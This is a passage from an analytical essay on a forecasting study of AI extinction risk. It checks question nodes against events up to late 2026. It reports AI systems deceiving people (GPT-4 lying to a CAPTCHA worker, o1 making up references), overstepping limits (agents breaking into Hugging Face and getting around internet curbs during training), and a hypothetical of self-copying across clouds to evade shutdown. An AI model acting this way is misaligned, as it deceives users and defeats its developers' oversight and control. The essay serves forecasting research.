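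When forecasters expect the danger to come also affects which questions they find informative. Both groups were nearly 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, which may be why the skeptics learned so little from capability milestones. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. A skeptic who expects the danger to come centuries from now could think alignment is extremely hard and still learn little from that about the risk before 2100.

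Expectations about alignment therefore seem to be one of several reasons for the pattern. The skeptics' low scores for alignment questions don't show which beliefs are responsible, because any one of them would be enough to produce a low score. FRI could test the role of timing by asking skeptics to assume that AI will displace humans by 2045 and then rate the alignment questions. If the scores stayed near zero, timing would not be the reason.

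### Why this is not an independent replication

The eight superforecasters took part in both studies, and they had debated these subjects with the concerned group for two months before they carefully rated the trees. FRI had also asked the skeptics to prepare by reading the same series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy. The two studies share a funder, a scoring method and some questions.

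When the superforecasters' preferences agree across the studies, as with lethal technology, this mostly shows that the same people held similar views a few months apart. Agreement among the concerned participants is somewhat better evidence because the concerned groups in the two studies only partly overlapped, although both came from the same list of candidates.

### Problems with the wording

The wording of the ARC Evals question matters most, because FRI's main finding about convergence depends on it. The question resolves yes only if evaluators conclude that leading AI systems can "successfully evade being deactivated" outside a controlled environment. One reader pointed out that this could be easy or hard. In the easy version, a system might copy itself to several cloud providers, paying each in a different way, so that new copies start when somebody deletes one. In the hard version,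 it might have to break into secured private computing clusters and run there. The reader thought this would take a team of human engineers, since the most advanced models need specialized hardware.

A skeptical participant had similar doubts. He noted that evaluators might find the abilities only in a very weak form, and that the answer could be yes even if no system used them or harmed anyone. He also expected a positive finding to make people work harder on safety. If skeptics were thinking of the weak form and concerned participants were thinking of the strong one, some of their disagreement would be about what the question meant.

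The ratings also changed with the amount of time people spent on them. Among the skeptics, the flash version of ARC Evals had a median score of 0.05%, compared with 0.90% for the hour-long version, although the two were worded almost identically. On the question about escalating disasters, the median concerned participant would have raised the estimate to 37% after a yes when answering in ten minutes. After about an hour's thought, the median estimate after a yes was 17%, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

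Better criteria would help, but Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that they would solve the problem completely. They credit a reviewer, Alex Lawsen, with pointing out that when forecasters suppose a question resolves yes, those who expect dangerous AI will imagine a frightening event, while skeptics will imagine one that barely meets the criteria. The two groups could give very different conditional forecasts even if they would react the same way to the same real event.

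## How to check nodes against events and forecasters against their predicted updates

By late 2026, AI systems had done several things that the interviewees had imagined as warnings. We can therefore check, at least in part, whether any node has resolved and whether forecasters changed their estimates as much as they said they would.

Neither the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) nor the forecasting site Metaculus appears to have resolved any of the 13 tree nodes. FRI posted questions based on only four of them (CX30, VL30, ZA50 and CX50) to public platforms, so only FRI could resolve the other nine. The assessments below are my own.

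| Node | Status, October 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AI (ZD30) | Met | OpenAI reported deceptive responses from its own model |
| Power-seeking shutdown (ZA50) | Arguable, probably met | OpenAI stopped a system that had got around its controls |
| AI in nuclear arms (HB30) | Arguable | US commanders plan to use AI in nuclear command, but only to support human decisions |
| AI autonomous purchasing (EX30) | Arguable | Shopping agents exist, but it is unclear how many people let them choose |
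| Deep learning revenue (VL30) | Open | Only one full two-year period is over |
| AI arms race (NG30) | Open | Both routes depend on figures for 2030 |
| Administrative disempowerment (CX30) | Open | No clear case on the required scale |
| Extinction-level pathogens (CQ30) | Open | Needs a panel of biologists |
| Mass deaths, ineffectual response (CX50) | Open | No such disaster has happened |
| AI executives or research productivity (EX50) | Open | No sign of either |
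| Failing social institutions (HS50) | Open | Depends on trends up to 2050 |
| High investment, low safety indicators (VL70) | Open | Its three-year window may be about to start |
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | Open | A yes cannot come before 2070 |

### Deceptive behavior (ZD30)

ZD30 can resolve "yes" in three ways, one of which requires only that a top AI lab publicly report "deceptive" behavior by its own state-of-the-art system. I would count OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report on what was then its leading reasoning model, as such a report. An automated monitor of the model's reasoning flagged fewer than 1% of its responses as deceptive. In some of these, a user had asked for references and the model had made up plausible ones that it could not check.

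ZD30 has no start date, so a literal reader could count an even earlier event. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, four months before the main survey, describes a test in which GPT-4 asked a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The superforecasters nonetheless gave ZD30 only a 32% chance of happening by 2030, so most of them must have either not known about the test or assumed that it didn't count. If it does count, they were estimating the effect of something that had already happened.

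### Power-seeking and the pauses at OpenAI (ZA50)

ZA50 resolves yes if developers try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it has autonomously done one of seven things, which include hacking and getting around its developers' attempts to curtail it. In October 2024, before the events of 2026, twelve forecasters on Metaculus gave this a 70% chance of happening by 2050.

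In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI moved to contain the agents after tracing the attack to them. In September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI also said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped a planned model release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

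The behavior qualifies in both the July and September cases, and the cost threshold doesn't rule out either case. It is harder to say whether the responses count as "disabling" a system. Shelving a release doesn't, because the company can keep using the system internally. Pausing training stops a system from changing but not necessarily from running. The pause on tool use comes much closer, as does stopping the September run, which ended the activity of the system that had misbehaved.

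The answer also depends on whether "an AI system" means the particular agents that were running or the underlying model. OpenAI disabled some of the agents but may only have restricted the model for a while. I lean toward yes, because the prompt was about conflicts that lead developers to shut a system down, and the September case fits.

### Money and rivalry

Deep learning revenue must at least double over every two-year period between 2023 and 2030, so VL30 can resolve early only if it fails. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. That growth is far faster than the node requires, but one company's sales are weak evidence about the whole market, and only estimates from the four named research firms count. In September 2025, the forecast on Metaculus'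 *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (2024) was 40%, based on 29 people, after moving 20 percentage points in one week.

NG30's private route requires investment in AI equal to 0.5% of world output in 2030, or roughly $600 billion at today's output. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that four companies planned to spend more than that in 2026. But the node refers to Stanford's AI Index Report, which counts money that investors put into private AI companies, not what public companies spend on their own data centers. FRI would have to choose a definition before anyone could settle the question. The government route also requires the Chinese and US economies to be closer in size than they have recently been.

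The same spending matters more for VL70, the experts' second-highest node. Its window opens when the world's cumulative spending on computing for machine learning reaches $1 trillion in 2022 dollars. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, and their plans for this year bring the two-year total to more than $1.1 trillion. Some of that pays for buildings and for computing unrelated to AI, but spending by other companies and in earlier years also counts. The world may therefore reach the threshold within a year or two, if it hasn't already.

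FRI would then have three years to convene the panel that judges whether alignment looks difficult. McCaslin and colleagues propose to follow up with their participants as questions resolve, beginning in 2030. Although VL70's deadline is 2070, its three-year window could close before that follow-up starts.

### Are the capability criteria of CX70 already behind us?

The first of CX70's two capability tests requires an average of 90% on questions in 57 subjects and at least 75% in every subject. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported an average of 92.3% for o1, so the 90% average had already been met two years ago.

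The second half may be impossible because of errors in the test itself, however capable AI becomes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a system that knows virology perfectly could score below 75% against the original answer key. Under a strict reading, CX70 could then resolve yes even in a world with safe and capable AI.

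A sensible judge would use a corrected version. The programming test is harder to settle because AI companies now mostly report results on more difficult benchmarks, but leading systems can easily solve interview-level problems. So in practice, the node's resolution will depend on the alignment criteria.

This changes what a yes would mean. The superforecasters may have taken a yes as a sign that nobody had built AGI, but little chance of that remains under the node's own definition. If they rated CX70 again with the criteria in front of them, I would expect a yes to raise their risk estimates, not lower them.

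### The mildest route

If my reading is right, ZD30 has resolved because a chatbot made up some references. That has very different implications for extinction than the incident the question's author had imagined, but both count equally under the final wording.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 0.25%. She thinks a serious deception of the kind the interviewee described is 5% likely by 2030 and would raise her estimate to 1.5%. A question about that event alone has a POM score of 4.7%. Suppose the question can also resolve yes if a laboratory publishes a report, which is 60% likely and would not change her estimate. The question is then 62% likely to resolve yes, and her estimate after a yes is only 0.29%. The POM score falls to 0.3%, making the question less than a tenth as informative.

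Her 0.29% is also wrong as a prediction of what she will believe. She should stay at 0.25% if the laboratory report appears and move to 1.5% if the serious event happens, so she can be coherent and still never believe 0.29%.

Ten of the 13 tree nodes have this structure in some form. CX30 has five routes, ZA50 has seven qualifying behaviors, and VL30 can rely on any one of four research firms. For example, an age-checking system that kept a tenth of a country's people off legal websites for three months might satisfy CX30. For HB30, an official's statement of intent is enough. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would support decisions in nuclear command but must never make them. His statement might count as a yes, although it is close to the opposite of what the interviewee feared.

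The three exceptions are CX50, CQ30 and VL70, which each require all of their conditions to hold. They scored unusually well among the superforecasters. CX50 had the highest mean score, and VL70 and CQ30 ranked first and second on POM-z. This is what we would expect if questions are less informative when any one of several conditions can satisfy them, but three nodes are too few to establish a rule, and the experts ranked CQ30 near the bottom.

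FRI knew about this danger, and its template asked question writers to think of cases in which a question would resolve wrongly in either direction. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that a strong signal may not cover enough of the relevant scenarios, which is a good reason to join alternatives with "or". This works when the alternatives are about equally serious. When they aren't, FRI could write a question for each one, or at least ask forecasters for a separate conditional estimate for each.

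### Did beliefs move as predicted?

On average, the superforecasters expected a yes on ZD30 to multiply their extinction estimates by 3.2, and the experts expected it to multiply theirs by 1.1. Nobody appears to have published new estimates from either group since FRI's last survey of the superforecasters, which ended in May 2024.

The superforecasters' average may have roughly tripled by then, but this wasn't a successful prediction, because two people accounted for the rise and OpenAI's report on o1 was still months away.

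The public series that FRI started in August 2024 is the closest thing to a rerun. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) rose from 1% in January 2025, with 44 forecasters, to 2% by October 2025, with 76. The increase could reflect news about AI or the opinions of the new forecasters.

The median isn't comparable with FRI's group figures either, because those are means. In January 2025 the mean on Metaculus was 19.1%. Eight people at 99% and 36 at 1% would produce almost exactly that mean and median. The Metaculus crowd looks more like the skeptical superforecasters when judged by its median and more like the concerned experts when judged by its mean.

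Metaculus also changed CX50. The Metaculus question *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is about whether the response would be insufficient if the deaths happened. The forecast rose from 69% in December 2024 to 80% in October 2025. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about governments, but the rise doesn't show whether they thought the deaths had become more likely.

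The series on Metaculus also pairs the ultimate question with each of the four nodes, which should allow a direct comparison with FRI's conditional estimates. The available figures come from Manifold, where very few people had traded on the matching question by May 2026:

| Node | Extinction risk after yes | Extinction risk after no |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking shutdown (ZA50) | 45% | 13% |
| Administrative disempowerment (CX30) | 34% | 8% |
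| Deep learning revenue (VL30) | 13% | 5% |

All three move in the direction that FRI's raters predicted, but prices this inconsistent can't be used to test anyone's predicted update. The first row implies an overall risk of at least 13%, and the last implies at most 13%. Both can be true only if traders are certain that no developer will shut down a power-seeking system and that revenue will keep doubling.

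FRI's later work covers different questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts from the 2022 tournament that had since come due. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, but the superforecasters who rated the trees said capability milestones would hardly change their estimates of extinction risk, so a surprise of this kind gives no reason to expect a large increase in those estimates.

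*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when FRI's expert panel expects AGI, using a demanding definition. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These superforecasters expect AGI no later than the experts do, but someone can expect it soon and still think extinction very unlikely. The panel's experts are a different sample from the eleven concerned people who rated the trees.

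### What a rerun would need

The first step is to ask the original 19 raters for their current estimates. FRI already has each person's prediction, so it can check each rater individually instead of relying on group averages. ZD30 is a poor node to start with because most superforecasters probably expected it to change their estimates little or not at all. An unchanged estimate would therefore match their predictions whether or not they had noticed the event.

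The predicted change for the experts is too small to detect with only the five who rated ZD30. A factor of 1.1 would raise their estimate from 16.8% to about 18.5%. If experts' estimates typically drifted by five percentage points between surveys for unrelated reasons, FRI would need about 70 experts for an 80% chance of detecting that change.

ZA50 is a better test, if FRI rules that it has resolved. Several superforecasters expected to learn something from it, and seven of them made a second prediction when they rated combinations of nodes in 2024. FRI could add up each person's answers for all the scenarios in which ZA50 happens and compare the total with that person's current belief.

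Even then, other news would also change forecasters' estimates. A forecaster's conditional estimate is what she expects to believe on average if the node resolves yes, across everything else that might happen in the meantime. She could triple her estimate after a shutdown and then cut it because governments responded well, without having predicted badly. Adding more people doesn't solve this, because they all live through the same events. Researchers could instead survey forecasters just before and just after a ruling, or tell a random half of a panel about an incident few people have heard of and compare the two halves' estimates.

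A rerun with new nodes would also have to be cheaper. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the writing, starting from a piece of text such as a news article. AI agents search the web, propose rough questions and add exact criteria. Other agents then check whether each question is good, unambiguous and resolvable by an AI agent.

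The system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499. A human forecaster checked 100 of these. Based on that check, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions were too flawed to resolve or lacked the data needed to resolve them, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The system's answers were wrong about 5% of the time. If it used interview prompts instead of news articles, a system like this could do much of the work of FRI's eight question writers.

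It could also make the problem of mild routes worse. The system keeps a question only if an AI agent would very certainly be able to resolve it. CX50, CQ30 and VL70 all depend on panels of experts, so they would probably fail this check, while a question about whether a lab had published the word "deceptive" would pass easily. A system for writing tree nodes would need another check, in which an agent finds the least alarming event that would resolve the question as yes and compares it with what the interviewee meant. The low error rates also come from questions that resolved within about three months, so nobody knows how well automatically written criteria would work for questions that run until 2050.

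Automation wouldn't reduce the time people spend on ratings either. Each superforecaster spent more than four hours on 13 questions, at 20 minutes each, and experts were noticeably less willing to judge questions than to suggest them. Language models could also supply ratings, but then the study would measure which questions the models rate as informative.

This system's short horizon limits its use as a source of extinction nodes but would be useful for testing the method. FRI has already run a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, which resolve within hours. With automatically written questions, it could do the same for politics or economics by choosing an outcome three months away, having people rate a dozen earlier events, and asking for new forecasts as each event resolves. A year of this would yield hundreds of predicted updates to compare with real ones.
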